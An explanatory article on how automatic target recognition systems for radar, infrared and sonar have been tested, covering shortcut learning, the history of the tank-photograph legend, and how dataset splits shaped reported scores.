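# What decades of automatic target recognition tests show about shortcut learning

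## Target recognition, its tests, and what counts as a shortcut

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns them to types. The data may come from radar, infrared cameras, sonar or ordinary video. Armed forces want such software mainly because their sensors produce more imagery than people can look at. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a planned drone, the Global Hawk, that was to collect enough radar data in a day to cover 140,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of North Korea. According to the paper, a team of seven analysts and a supervisor needed about thirty minutes to produce a single target report.

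Many systems therefore assist an analyst instead of replacing one. The most autonomous kind is a missile that picks its own target after launch. In *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997) reviewed ten years of US Army work and judged that acceptable autonomous operation was not yet achievable.

Records of automatic target recognition (ATR) tests run from the early 1960s to 2026. They include a famous story, probably untrue, about a network that sorted tank photographs by something other than the tanks. Machine learning researchers now call this fault shortcut learning, and some of its earliest measured cases come from ATR tests.

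### From a wide image to a named vehicle

Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that MIT runs for the US military, built its radar systems as a chain of three stages. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes each stage.

A prescreener searches the whole image for bright spots. It compares each small cell of the image with a ring of 80 cells around it and flags the cell when (X − μ)/σ > K. Here X is the brightness of the cell, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ring, and K is a threshold that the designer sets. The software groups neighboring flagged cells and cuts out a small image, called a chip, around each group.

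A discriminator then discards chips that don't look like a vehicle. It slides and rotates a vehicle-sized rectangle until the rectangle holds as much radar energy as possible, which gives the object's position and orientation. Then it measures texture, because a vehicle concentrates its returned power in a few very bright points, while trees and scrub spread it out. This stage removes most natural objects but keeps most buildings and bridges.

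The classifier compares each remaining chip with stored reference images, 72 for each vehicle type, one for every five degrees of aspect angle (the direction the target faces relative to the sensor). It gives the chip the label of the best match, or "clutter" if no match reaches a minimum score.

Each stage removes false alarms but also loses some real targets. In the 1997 version of the chain, Novak and colleagues measured a detection probability of 0.95 after the prescreener, with 30 false alarms per square kilometer. After the discriminator, the detection probability was 0.90, with about one false alarm per square kilometer, and after the classifier it was 0.80, with about 0.1. Over the Global Hawk's planned daily coverage, there would be 4.2 million false alarms a day after the prescreener and about 14,000 after the classifier.

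Some newer systems combine the stages. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained one network to locate and classify vehicles in infrared video frames in a single pass. But much academic radar work tests only the last stage, using chips already cropped with the vehicle in the center. The images in MSTAR, a public dataset from a 1990s US program, are in this form, so a score on them measures how well a system classifies vehicles, not how well it would find them.

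### What the sensors record

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path, and it works at night and through cloud. Each pixel holds information about the energy and timing of the echoes. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points where its metal surfaces send the beam straight back. Novak and colleagues printed an image of an army truck in which the brightest return comes from a corner of the cargo bed, where two walls and the floor meet. The vehicle blocks the beam from reaching the ground behind it, which appears as a dark shadow. The rest of the image, mainly the surrounding ground, is called clutter.

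The clutter usually takes up most of the image chip. In ATRNet-STAR, a recent SAR dataset of civilian vehicles, the median box around a vehicle covers about an eighth of its chip.

SAR images also have a grain, called speckle, because reflections from surfaces within the same small patch of ground interfere with one another. Dudgeon (1998) noted in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* that changing the beam's direction by a few degrees hardly alters a target's geometry but significantly changes the speckle. A larger change in the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the sensor points, alters the geometry too.

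All this makes errors hard to spot by eye. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only a well-trained, experienced eye can pick out subtle differences between such images. Few people would notice a pattern in speckle as easily as they would notice that all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass.

Thermal infrared cameras mostly record heat that objects emit, commonly at wavelengths of 3 to 5 or 8 to 12 micrometers. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Infrared Measurements of Wheeled and Tracked Vehicles* (2011) lists the parts of a vehicle that reveal it: exhaust outlets, radiators, tires, suspension, and metal warmed by the engine or the sun. The same tank therefore looks different when it is cold, when it is idling and after it has been driven, and the procedure calls for measurements in all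 of these states. If a test crew filmed one vehicle type with its engine running and another type cold, engine heat alone would be enough to tell the two types apart.

The background also changes. *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024) includes two thermal images of the same place on the North Carolina coast, taken at different times of day. Land is brighter than water in one image and darker in the other.

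### How testers keep score

Detection probability is the share of the targets present that a system reports. The probability of a false alarm is harder to define because, as Dudgeon pointed out, it is hard to count the separate opportunities for a false alarm in a stretch of terrain. Testers therefore count false alarms per square kilometer. Lowering the detection threshold raises both detections and false alarms, so neither figure means much without the other. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other over a range of thresholds.

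The basic record for naming is the confusion matrix, which lists how often the system gives each label to each kind of object. The rows of the matrix below, from the 1993 Lincoln system, cover man-made clutter and vehicles under radar camouflage, and include only objects that had passed the first two stages.

| Actual object | Called tank | Called personnel carrier | Called howitzer | Called clutter |
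|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Armored personnel carrier | 0% | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Howitzer | 0% | 13% | 71% | 16% |
| Clutter | 0% | 14% | 0% | 86% |

The share of targets that a system both detects and names correctly is its detection rate multiplied by its naming accuracy on the targets it detects. The whole chain reported 70 percent of the camouflaged vehicles as targets and named 85 percent of those correctly, so it detected and correctly named about 60 percent of all the camouflaged vehicles.

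The probability of correct classification reduces such a matrix to one number, the share of test objects that receive the right label. Its meaning depends on which labels the classifier can give. Under a forced decision, the classifier must assign every chip to one of the types in its training set, and guessing among ten equally common types scores 10 percent. Other classifiers may answer "unknown" when no type fits well enough. Novak and colleagues included two confusers in their test, vehicles that the classifier had no references for, and counted "unknown" as the correct answer for them. A score that includes confusers measures a harder task than a forced-decision score does, so the two are not directly comparable.

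### Shortcuts and three other failures

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as those of real use. The paper places them among the many rules that fit the training images. Some of these rules also work on new images from the same source, and fewer still keep working when conditions change. Shortcuts work on the new images but fail when conditions change.

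"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the toy example of a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. At least three features could be used to sort these pictures correctly: the object's shape, its number of white pixels, and its position. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects. Testing it only on pictures with the original layout could not have shown which of the three features it used.

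For ATR, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but not under the conditions where the system is meant to work. The second condition matters because the ground around a target is sometimes good evidence. Dudgeon wanted recognizers to use terrain maps and operational knowledge such as "SCUDs like to hide near tree lines". The tree line is a useful cue if missile launchers hide near trees wherever the system will fly, but it is a shortcut if they stood near trees only because a test crew parked them there. To tell which is true, one has to know how the crew collected the images and where the system will be used, because the images alone are not enough.

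Accounts of ATR failing outside its tests often mix shortcuts with other problems. For instance, Ratches and colleagues wrote that the algorithms of the early 1980s performed significantly worse on new targets or in new environmental conditions, which are separate problems.

New conditions are a distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a system is trained on and the data it is later given. A shift can hurt even a classifier that uses only the vehicle, since a truck's outline changes between steep and shallow angles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on the 40 vehicle types of ATRNet-STAR and varied the depression angle while holding the number of training images fixed. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent at that angle. Across all the training sets, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest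 training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. The images still showed the ground, so some of that loss may come from background cues that stopped working, but a changed view of the vehicle is enough to cause such a loss without any shortcut.

A new target belongs to a class that was not in the training data. The correct answer is "unknown", which a forced-decision classifier cannot give, however well it identifies the vehicles it was trained on.

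Adversaries may also try to deceive a recognizer with camouflage or decoys. The 1993 Lincoln system detected every uncovered vehicle and 70 percent of those under radar camouflage, but the uncovered result is inflated because Novak and colleagues had used those same images for training. Decoys imitate targets instead of hiding them. *Novel concept for the emulation of ground-target diurnal infrared signatures* (Sanders, 1998) described dummy armored vehicles fitted with water tanks. Sanders calculated how thick the tanks had to be to match the heat capacity of armor plate, and their surface temperature closely followed that of thick metal through a full day and night. Even a recognizer that relied on exactly the intended thermal cue would mistake these decoys for real vehicles.

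An opponent can also plant a shortcut in the training data. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes doctored MSTAR training data in which a single altered background pixel, or extra speckle added only to the ground, reveals the class.

A network that relies on the ground around a target needs training images from other sites, one that fails at a missing viewing angle needs training images closer to that angle, and one that meets a vehicle it was not trained on needs a way to answer "unknown". A developer cannot tell from a falling score which of these fixes is needed. The infrared network of Safdar and colleagues scored 99.6 percent in mean average precision, a combined measure of finding and naming targets, at the distances it had trained on, which went up to 2.5 kilometers. At 3 kilometers it scored 37.7 percent. They suggest smaller targets, lost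 detail and changed clutter as probable reasons, but do not separate the effects of each.

### A test that picks the wrong classifier

A hypothetical example shows how a classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass an ordinary test. The classifier must identify ten vehicle types from images that contain two cues, the vehicle and the ground. The vehicle indicates the right type 90 percent of the time, wherever the image was taken. The ground indicates the right type 99 percent of the time on the test range, because the crew parked each type on its own patch, but only 10 percent of the time elsewhere, which is no better than guessing.

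Training favors whatever lowers the error on the range images, where the ground cue is wrong 1 percent of the time and the vehicle cue 10 percent. It therefore favors the ground even when a network has access to both cues. If the cues err independently and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other types, the ground cue is right and the vehicle cue wrong in 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9 percent of cases, and the reverse holds in 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9 percent. When the cues disagree, the ground cue is eleven times as likely as the vehicle cue to be right, so the best possible rule on the range is to follow the ground every time. Real networks weigh graded evidence rather than two final answers and will usually blend the cues to some extent, but training still pushes them toward the ground.

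Suppose the developer sets aside a random portion of the range images as a test. A classifier that relies on the ground scores 99 percent on these images, and one that relies on the vehicle scores 90 percent. In use, the first scores 10 percent and the second still scores 90 percent, so the test ranked the worse classifier higher.

A bigger test set would not fix this. With 3,000 held-out images, the standard error of the 99 percent score is about 0.2 points, so the score is already precise, but it measures the wrong quantity. Random splits of SAR chips also put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, because chips of one vehicle at neighboring aspect angles are almost identical. Shaya gives this as the reason never to re-split the data at random.

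Images from a second site would expose the ground-follower. So would covering the vehicle in the test chips, since the ground-follower would stay at 99 percent and the vehicle-follower would drop to 10. The covering test works only if the developer doesn't retrain the network, because training a new one on covered chips shows whether the ground carries class information, not whether the original network uses it. Shaya's MSTAR figure of 73.3 percent comes from a network trained and tested on images with the vehicle blanked out. It shows that the ground carries class information, but not how much a network trained on whole chips relies on it.

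The 99 percent in the example is a correct measurement and accurately predicts how the classifier would do on more images from the same range, but it doesn't support the claim that the classifier recognizes vehicles. A test is valid to the degree that its score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so the same score can support a modest claim without supporting a larger one. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that appeared to tell colors apart in a maze, a story they heard from a researcher and later confirmed by email. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer do the task once the experimenters controlled for odor.

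A military buyer needs to know whether a target recognition system will work in places, in seasons and on vehicles that its developers never recorded. Testing on a random split of range images provides no evidence either way.

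## The tank photographs story and the project behind it

The best-known story about target recognition involves a random split of this kind. In the version that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set and kept the rest for testing. The network classified every test photograph correctly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees alone on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

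Yudkowsky warned that he had come across several versions of the story and had never found an original source. Nobody else seems to have found one either. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes more than five years of failed searching by several people and concludes that the story is a legend.

### How the versions differ

Gwern collected about twenty versions of the story, which agree on little except the tanks. The table below compares seven of them. They come from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart (1992), a post by Fernando Pereira to the RISKS forum on computer hazards (1994), a web page by Fraser (1998), a Rice University lecture (2002), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2006), a filmed interview with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (2011), and a beginner's guide to AI by Blay Whitby (2012). Two of the seven versions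 mention the perceptron, a simple trainable network that Frank Rosenblatt invented in the late 1950s.

| Version | Setting | What gave the pictures away | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus | US Army, early days of the perceptron | Shadows: tanks in sun, empty woods under cloud | The researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| Pereira | A US defense contractor, no date | Average brightness | The client supplied new images |
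| Fraser | The Pentagon, 1980s | Color of the sky: tanks under cloud, empty woods in sun | The Pentagon ordered new photographs |
| Rice lecture | US military, 1991 Gulf War | Picture quality: clear photos of friendly tanks, fuzzy spy photos of enemy ones | Unmanned tanks fired at everything or at nothing |
| Hayles | The army, no date | Clouds | New pictures showed real and plywood tanks in one landscape |
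| Minsky | A US research institution, perceptron era | Two rolls of film, developed differently | The researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby | A research team, no date | Angle of the shadows: tanks in the morning, none after lunch | The network reported a tank that a sand dune hid completely |

The weather in Fraser's version is the reverse of the weather in the Dreyfus version. In Hayles's version, the network has to tell real tanks from plywood copies instead of detecting whether a tank is present.

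Some differences between the versions change the lesson. In Yudkowsky's version, the network passes its held-out test. In a 2001 version by Andrew Ilachinski, the network fails as soon as it is given images from outside its training set. An ordinary held-out test would catch that failure, so Ilachinski's version gives no reason to distrust such tests.

### Following the story back

Yudkowsky and Fraser both describe 200 photographs, with half of each kind held back. In Fraser's version, the network would run on a camera fitted to each tank and warn the crew of threats, and the scientists locked the held-back photographs in a vault. Fraser conceded that the story "might be apocryphal" but thought this didn't matter. Four years earlier, Pereira had ended his post by asking if anyone knew whether it had really happened. A chemistry tutorial from the same year, by Royston Goodacre and colleagues,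 credits the story to a BBC television program.

Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, seems to have told it before that. A similar story appears in a BBC documentary series from November 1991. In their 1992 article, the Dreyfus brothers introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). Hubert Dreyfus also published the passage almost word for word in a book that year, but left out "the legend of", as Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Neither text cites a source. The book was a revision of one from 1972, which doesn't contain the story.

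Minsky knew many of the people who built early networks, but he named no person, place or date when he told the tank story. His account is therefore weaker evidence than the story he told just before it, which he had witnessed himself. An Italian friend of his had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and saw that the notes in one bottom corner of the page differed between the two sets. The friend checked and agreed that the machine had used them.

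Memories go back further than print. One person recalled in 2017 having heard the story in 1984, with pigeons in place of the network.

Kaufman gave several reasons to think someone made the story up. The story lets the listener feel cleverer than the experts. Many people would have worked on such a project, yet none has come forward to correct it. He also argued that the events could only have happened five or ten years before 1992, so the people calling it a legend should have been able to find out whether it was true. He withdrew that last argument in 2017, after a reader pointed him to a tank recognizer from the early 1960s.

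### The Philco tank recognizer

Laveen Kanal, Neil Randall and Thomas Harley built that recognizer at Philco, an electronics company that Ford bought in 1961. Nilsson (2010), who joined a competing group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1961, describes how it worked.

The pictures came from film that a U-2 reconnaissance plane shot during Army tank maneuvers at Fort Drum, New York. Philco's equipment scanned a small section of the film, sharpened the edges in it and reduced it to a grid of ones and zeros. The grid measured 22 by 12 cells at first and 32 by 32 later. The designers divided it into 24 overlapping blocks of 8 by 8 cells, and each block cast a vote. With x₁ to x₆₄ standing for the cells of a block, the block voted "tank" when

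w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄ > t

where the weights w and the threshold t were fixed in advance for that block. A second stage counted the votes, and the system reported a tank if enough blocks had voted for one. In the early hardware the weights were resistors, and a circuit added up the currents.

This is a layered network of threshold units. The designers calculated its weights from statistics on 50 images with tanks and 50 without, instead of correcting them after each mistake as Rosenblatt did with perceptrons.

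They then tested it on 50 other images of each kind. Every image with a tank got at least 11 votes out of 24, and every image without one got at most 7, so any cutoff between those numbers sorted all 100 correctly. All 24 blocks were right on almost half the images. Kanal and Randall wrote that the performance "exceeded all expectations".

Even with a perfect score on 50 tanks, the true miss rate on images of the same kind could be as high as about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. These images were also easy, since every tank was, as Nilsson points out, already isolated and in a standard position.

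Could this system have learned the weather? It couldn't have used the color of the sky, because a camera pointing down at a tank doesn't photograph the sky. Average brightness is a harder case, and here the preprocessing matters. The team used a Laplacian, an operation that compares each point of an image with its neighbors. If f(x, y) is the brightness at a point, a common form of it is

L(x, y) = f(x+1, y) + f(x−1, y) + f(x, y+1) + f(x, y−1) − 4f(x, y).

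Adding the same amount c to every point adds 4c and subtracts 4c, so L stays the same. Harley, Kanal and colleagues chose the Laplacian partly for this reason. In a 1962 report that Gwern quotes, they wrote that it "eliminates absolute brightness scale" and also removes gradual changes in brightness across the picture. A recognizer that receives only the Laplacian's output can't simply measure the total light in the scene, which is what Minsky's perceptron supposedly did.

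But the Laplacian doesn't remove every trace of lighting. If all the brightness values in one picture are 20 percent lower than in another, its values of L are 20 percent lower too, and a fixed threshold will find fewer edges in it. Shadows, which are the cue in the Dreyfus version, also have edges, so a wood in sunshine would still differ from the same wood under cloud after this step.

The team's choice of pictures determined whether that cue was available. Nilsson prints a typical tank image and says the others are similar but without the tank. Gwern thinks the lighting was much the same throughout, which counts against a weather cue. However, Gwern was judging from a few published pictures rather than a log of when the plane took each frame.

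Kanal remembered the project as a success. In a 1991 foreword, which Gwern quotes, he wrote that the method worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports of the previously unclassified project. The team could not publish those results. The agency then moved the promised funding to a group working on optical filtering. Ford had closed Philco's research labs by 1966, and Harley told Nilsson that management ordered the group to end its pattern recognition work.

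Kanal was describing his own work almost thirty years later, and an agency can classify a report for reasons other than the project's success. The loss of funding might suggest that the sponsor was less impressed than Kanal thought. Still, none of the three men is on record describing a failure like the one in the story.

### Fredkin's question

Gwern traces the legend to Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who had run an imaging company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. In 2013 Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the story came from a remark he had made from the audience at a Los Angeles meeting about half a century earlier. Someone there had presented a "random net" that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net might only have learned to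 tell a bright picture from a dim one.

Fredkin raised the objection without claiming that anyone had checked it. In Gwern's reconstruction, the speakers were Kanal and Randall, who could not answer on the spot. People in the audience repeated the objection as a good point about method, and after enough retellings, people described the possible flaw as something that had happened. Later tellers had to invent how the researchers had found out, which would explain why the endings vary so much. The Army's secrecy kept Kanal and Randall from publishing results that might have corrected the rumor, and Dreyfus gave the story a fixed form that others could copy.

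This happened quickly in a better-documented case. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, to see whether people would notice. The following year a blogger retold this as the story of a network that had gone wrong by accident.

Fredkin's account of the meeting only partly fits the Philco project. Kanal and Randall presented a paper on tank detection in August 1964, at a Los Angeles electronics convention that Nilsson cites. The city matches Fredkin's account, and the date is close. But "random net" poorly describes Philco's carefully laid out blocks and better suits a perceptron, whose connections Rosenblatt wired at random. Fredkin also remembered one picture with tanks and one without, not a hundred of each. He may have misremembered, or he may have heard a different talk.

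Gwern's boldest claim is that the project behind the story could not have had the fault, because its designers had built their dataset correctly. The claim holds only if the project was Philco's, and even then the Laplacian alone doesn't establish it.

Projects other than Philco's could also be the source of the story. Nilsson recalls that his group at SRI tried its MINOS machines on tanks in aerial photographs, also with Army money. Murray (1961) described perceptron experiments on tasks required to interpret aerial photographs. Gwern replies that if another program were the source, its reports should have surfaced after half a century.

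At least one program stayed secret for decades. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) used declassified files to give the first published record of the CIA photographic interpretation center's secret work on the perceptron from 1963 to 1966. A January 1966 contract document in those files lists four other recognizers, including SRI's Minos II, and states that all the systems so far had "serious deficiencies" for operational use. That phrase could describe a network that had learned the weather instead of the tanks, but it could also describe one that failed whenever a tank was turned sideways.

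One declassified report from that year, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), gives scores for a trainable system tested on tanks against other backgrounds. The censors removed the name of the contractor that ran the test. The system got 88.9 percent of the tanks and 61.4 percent of the backgrounds right, for an overall score of 84.3 percent. These figures imply that about five out of six test samples were tanks, so a device that answered "tank" every time would have scored about 83 percent.

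In the report's appendix, the contractor also complained that each company seemed to choose test photographs that suited its own device, "since good results promote any program". The contractor asked for a shared library of film showing many kinds of target in different seasons, surroundings and film qualities. So people in the field knew in 1966 that a score depended on who had picked the pictures, whether or not the story of a network confusing tanks with sunshine is true.

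The evidence makes the familiar story very unlikely. A disaster that embarrassed the Pentagon should have left at least one witness, and the details change with every teller. It is much harder to rule out that some 1960s classifier relied partly on lighting and that nobody looked into it.

### Whether to keep telling it

Many people who doubt the story tell it anyway. Fraser called it a perfect illustration of the trouble with neural networks, and Yudkowsky offered it as a parable that might or might not be fact. It works well as a parable because it is short and easy to follow, and its better versions show how a network can score perfectly on held-out pictures without having learned to recognize tanks.

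Gwern would rather drop the tank story, partly because it exaggerates dataset bias, the flaw in collected data that gives rise to shortcuts. Developers now commonly even out the brightness of images before training and add artificially lightened and darkened copies. They often start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs. They can also draw a heatmap of the image regions that affect the answer, which would look odd if the tank weren't among them. Gwern thinks a modern network is unlikely to be deployed with this fault.

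That seems right for average brightness, but most of these measures would do little against a cue with its own shape or texture, such as the ground beneath a vehicle. Gwern accepts that a broader kind of bias exists and cites measurements by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros (2011). They trained a classifier to find cars in one public photo collection, and its score fell from 57 to 36 percent when they ran it on another. Gwern is somewhat reassured that the score stayed well above zero, though a buyer who had been promised 57 percent would probably be less so.

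Gwern also objects that the story makes neural networks look like toys whose failures are funny and easy to diagnose. Some evidence suggests that it hurt the field's reputation with the military. According to Defense One's *Neural nets find niche*, skeptics used past failures to hold down funding, and almost everyone working on neural networks had heard the tank story. One Air Force physicist still did research on neural networks but avoided the term when he discussed money. The article doesn't show that anyone lost a grant because of the story, which would be a poor basis for a funding decision.

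Gwern also worries that the story draws attention from the more serious problem of systems that pursue the wrong goal, which better data can't fix the way it can fix a biased dataset. Even if that problem deserves more attention, someone who has to judge a target recognizer still needs to know which parts of an image it relies on.

Gwern asks why people repeat a fiction instead of giving real examples if dataset bias is so serious. There are now enough real examples to answer that question, and several are on Gwern's list. In a contest to identify fish in photographs, networks could guess the species from the boat. A network that read X-rays used annotations on the film to identify the hospital, and hospitals specialize in different injuries. In the Second World War, the Soviet army used its own tanks to train dogs to attack tanks, and the dogs then ran toward Soviet tanks instead of German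 ones, apparently because they knew the smell of the fuel. Shaya's result on MSTAR chips with the vehicle blanked out points to the same risk in radar images.

Gwern notes that ordinary held-out data exposed most of the cases on the list. The fish classifier, for example, failed on the contest's own validation images. That is a fair reason not to treat every case as a hidden failure, but this check depends on someone holding out the right data, such as pictures from other boats.

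The closest real match to the tank story comes from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose team wanted a classifier to recognize 54 kinds of insects. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, sorted into boxes by kind, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol that looked different from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects to tell the kinds apart.

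This is a better example for teachers to use, because Dietterich reported it himself and his account includes both the cause and how his team found it. He knew the tank story and still made the same mistake, which suggests that hearing the legend is not much protection. His advice was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". The students could have shuffled the vials in a few minutes, but randomizing tanks takes crews, fuel and weeks on a test range, because every type has to stand on every patch of ground and in every kind of weather.

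## Infrared and sonar recognizers: how the test set decided the score

Randomly dividing data between training and testing protects a test less well when the dataset is small. In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terry Sejnowski published a study of a small neural network that used sonar echoes to distinguish a metal cylinder, standing in for a mine, from a roughly cylindrical rock. They had 208 echoes, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from rock. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the description Scott Fahlman maintained for the public copy of the data, records how the score changed when they divided the echoes differently between training and testing.

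### Two ways to divide 208 echoes

The sonar sent out a chirp, a pulse of rising frequency. The dataset represented each echo as 60 numbers, each giving the energy in one frequency band. The echo depends on the object's aspect angle, and the collection spanned 90 degrees for the cylinder and 180 for the rock.

Gorman and Sejnowski first divided the echoes at random into 13 groups of 16. They trained on 12 groups, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until each group had been the test set once. Some groups gave poor results, presumably because they held echoes from angles that were scarce in the other 12.

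They then tried to represent every angle fairly in both the training and test sets. The data didn't record the angles in detail, so they grouped the echoes into clusters by similarity and divided each cluster between the two sets, which had 104 echoes each. The table gives the share of test echoes that the network classified correctly. Hidden units are the units between a network's inputs and outputs, and more of them allow more complicated rules.

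| Hidden units | Random groups | Balanced halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| 6 | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| 12 | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| 24 | 84.5% | 89.2% |

Balancing the angles raised the test score of the network with 12 hidden units by 5.7 points, even though it trained on only 104 echoes instead of 192. It scored 99.8 percent on the training echoes both times, so the difference appeared only in the test score. The network without hidden units did worse on the balanced halves, so they were not an easier test for every classifier.

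The size of the gain is uncertain because there are so few echoes. The standard errors of the two 12-unit scores are roughly 2.5 and 2.9 points, so the gap between the scores is about one and a half times its own standard error. The published spread for the balanced test, 1.8 points, understates the uncertainty because it comes from ten training runs on a single division of the data.

Both scores are valid. The balanced test estimates how well the network does when its training covers every angle, and the random test estimates how well it does when chance determines which angles it covers. Dividing each cluster also ensured that most test echoes had near-duplicates in the training half. Gorman and Sejnowski did this deliberately, to remove the effect of missing angles, whereas in the radar case such near-duplicates are a reason to distrust a random split.

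A navy would also want the score on other cylinders and rocks in other waters, which neither test measures. A nearest-neighbor classifier, a much simpler method that copies the label of the most similar stored echo, got 82.7 percent, which suggests how well similarity alone could do. Three trained people scored between 88 and 97 percent, but they may have used information in the raw sound that is missing from the 60 numbers.

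None of this is evidence of a shortcut, because a missing angle can also lower the score of a network that uses only the object's own echo.

### The Comanche images

The US Army ran into the same problem with many more images. For its Comanche helicopter program, it collected thermal images of hot and cold vehicles in California, Arizona and Michigan, in winter and summer, by day and night. Army researchers worked with two sets of images from this collection. The SIG set had 13,860 images of ten vehicle types standing in the open. The ROI set had 3,456 images of five of those types in less favorable conditions, with the vehicles in or near clutter, against different backgrounds and in various kinds of weather.

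*Automatic Target Recognition Using Wavelet-Based Vector Quantization* (Chan and Nasrabadi, 1997) trained a classifier on SIG and tested it on ROI. For each vehicle type and viewing direction, the classifier cuts out a suitably sized rectangle to remove some of the background. It enlarges the rectangle to a standard size and splits it into four versions that hold coarse and fine detail. It then compares each version with stored templates and chooses the vehicle type with the smallest total error.

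This classifier correctly identified 99.72 percent of the SIG images and 75.12 percent of the ROI images. The gap overstates the effect of the new conditions, because the classifier had trained on the SIG images. Chan and Nasrabadi also chose the best of 35 rounds of training by its ROI score, so 75.12 percent is probably a little too high.

They then pooled the two sets, trained on a random 80 percent of each and tested on the rest. The overall score was 93.53 percent, and the score on the ROI test images was 91.03 percent. Given the sizes of the sets, these figures imply a score of about 94 percent on unseen SIG images. So the classifier scored about 6 points lower on new images taken in familiar, favorable conditions than on images it had trained on, and about 19 points lower still on images taken in unfamiliar conditions. This split is approximate because the 94 percent comes from the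 retrained classifier and ROI has a different mix of vehicles.

The same design scored 75 or 91 percent on ROI images, depending on whether it had trained on others from that set. Chan and Nasrabadi concluded that the classifier had learned "some characteristics of the ROI data". It may have learned how the vehicles' heat patterns look in those conditions, which would be useful elsewhere, or only what particular patches of ground look like. With a random split, either one raises the score. The rectangles limited how much ground was in the images, but the largest kept more than 60 percent of the chip, so the classifier could still have learned from the background.

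Changing the algorithm usually made less difference than changing the training images. A system of convolutional networks by Vincent Mirelli and Syed Rizvi scored 73.41 percent on the full ROI set. Six years later, *Fusion of FLIR automatic target recognition algorithms* (2003) compared four very different classifiers, which all scored between 73.5 and about 77 percent. Combining the four improved on the best by about 6.5 percent, to between 82 and 84 percent, still well below the 91 percent that a single classifier reached after training on some of the harder images. Li, Zheng and colleagues published a broader comparison in 2001. VisionBib's *ATR -- IR, Infra-Red, Thermal, Applications* lists it as covering five neural and statistical methods and two that match images against models of the targets.

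Poor design did lower the score. When Chan and Nasrabadi left out the step that separates coarse from fine detail, the ROI score dropped to 62.5 percent. The score on the training images fell only from 99.7 to 97.6 percent, so a developer who checked only that score would have thought the step almost worthless.

The background, clutter and weather all changed together in the ROI set, so we can't attribute its lower scores to any one of them. Testers could have varied the collection's sites, seasons and engine states one at a time. Casasent and Patnaik (2007), in *Minace filter tests on the Comanche IR database*, did treat the vehicles' thermal state as a separate variation, and it is probably the hardest one to cover for infrared.

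### Why thermal signatures vary

A vehicle's thermal image depends on more than the state of its engine. The sun warms whichever side faces it, so the bright side changes during the day. Rain cools the surfaces and evens out their temperatures, while fog weakens the radiation before it reaches the camera. Thick metal stays warm long after thin panels have cooled, so the image also depends on the vehicle's recent history.

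The ground has its own daily cycle. Ratches and colleagues define contrast as

C = (I_t − I_b) / I_b

where I_t is the intensity of the target and I_b the average intensity of the background. A parked vehicle that is warmer than the soil has a positive contrast. If it cools faster than the soil after sunset, the contrast shrinks to zero and then becomes negative, and the vehicle turns from a bright shape into a dark one.

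Software can correct for part of this. Chan and Nasrabadi subtracted the mean m from each pixel value x and divided by the standard deviation s:

z = (x − m) / s

If every pixel changes from x to ax + b, with a greater than zero, z stays the same. This removes differences in both overall brightness and contrast, while the Laplacian in the Philco tank recognizer removed only those in brightness. But it works only if a and b are the same for every pixel and a is positive. A hot engine breaks the first condition because it brightens one corner of the vehicle but not the rest, and a reversal from bright to dark breaks the second because it makes the value of a negative.

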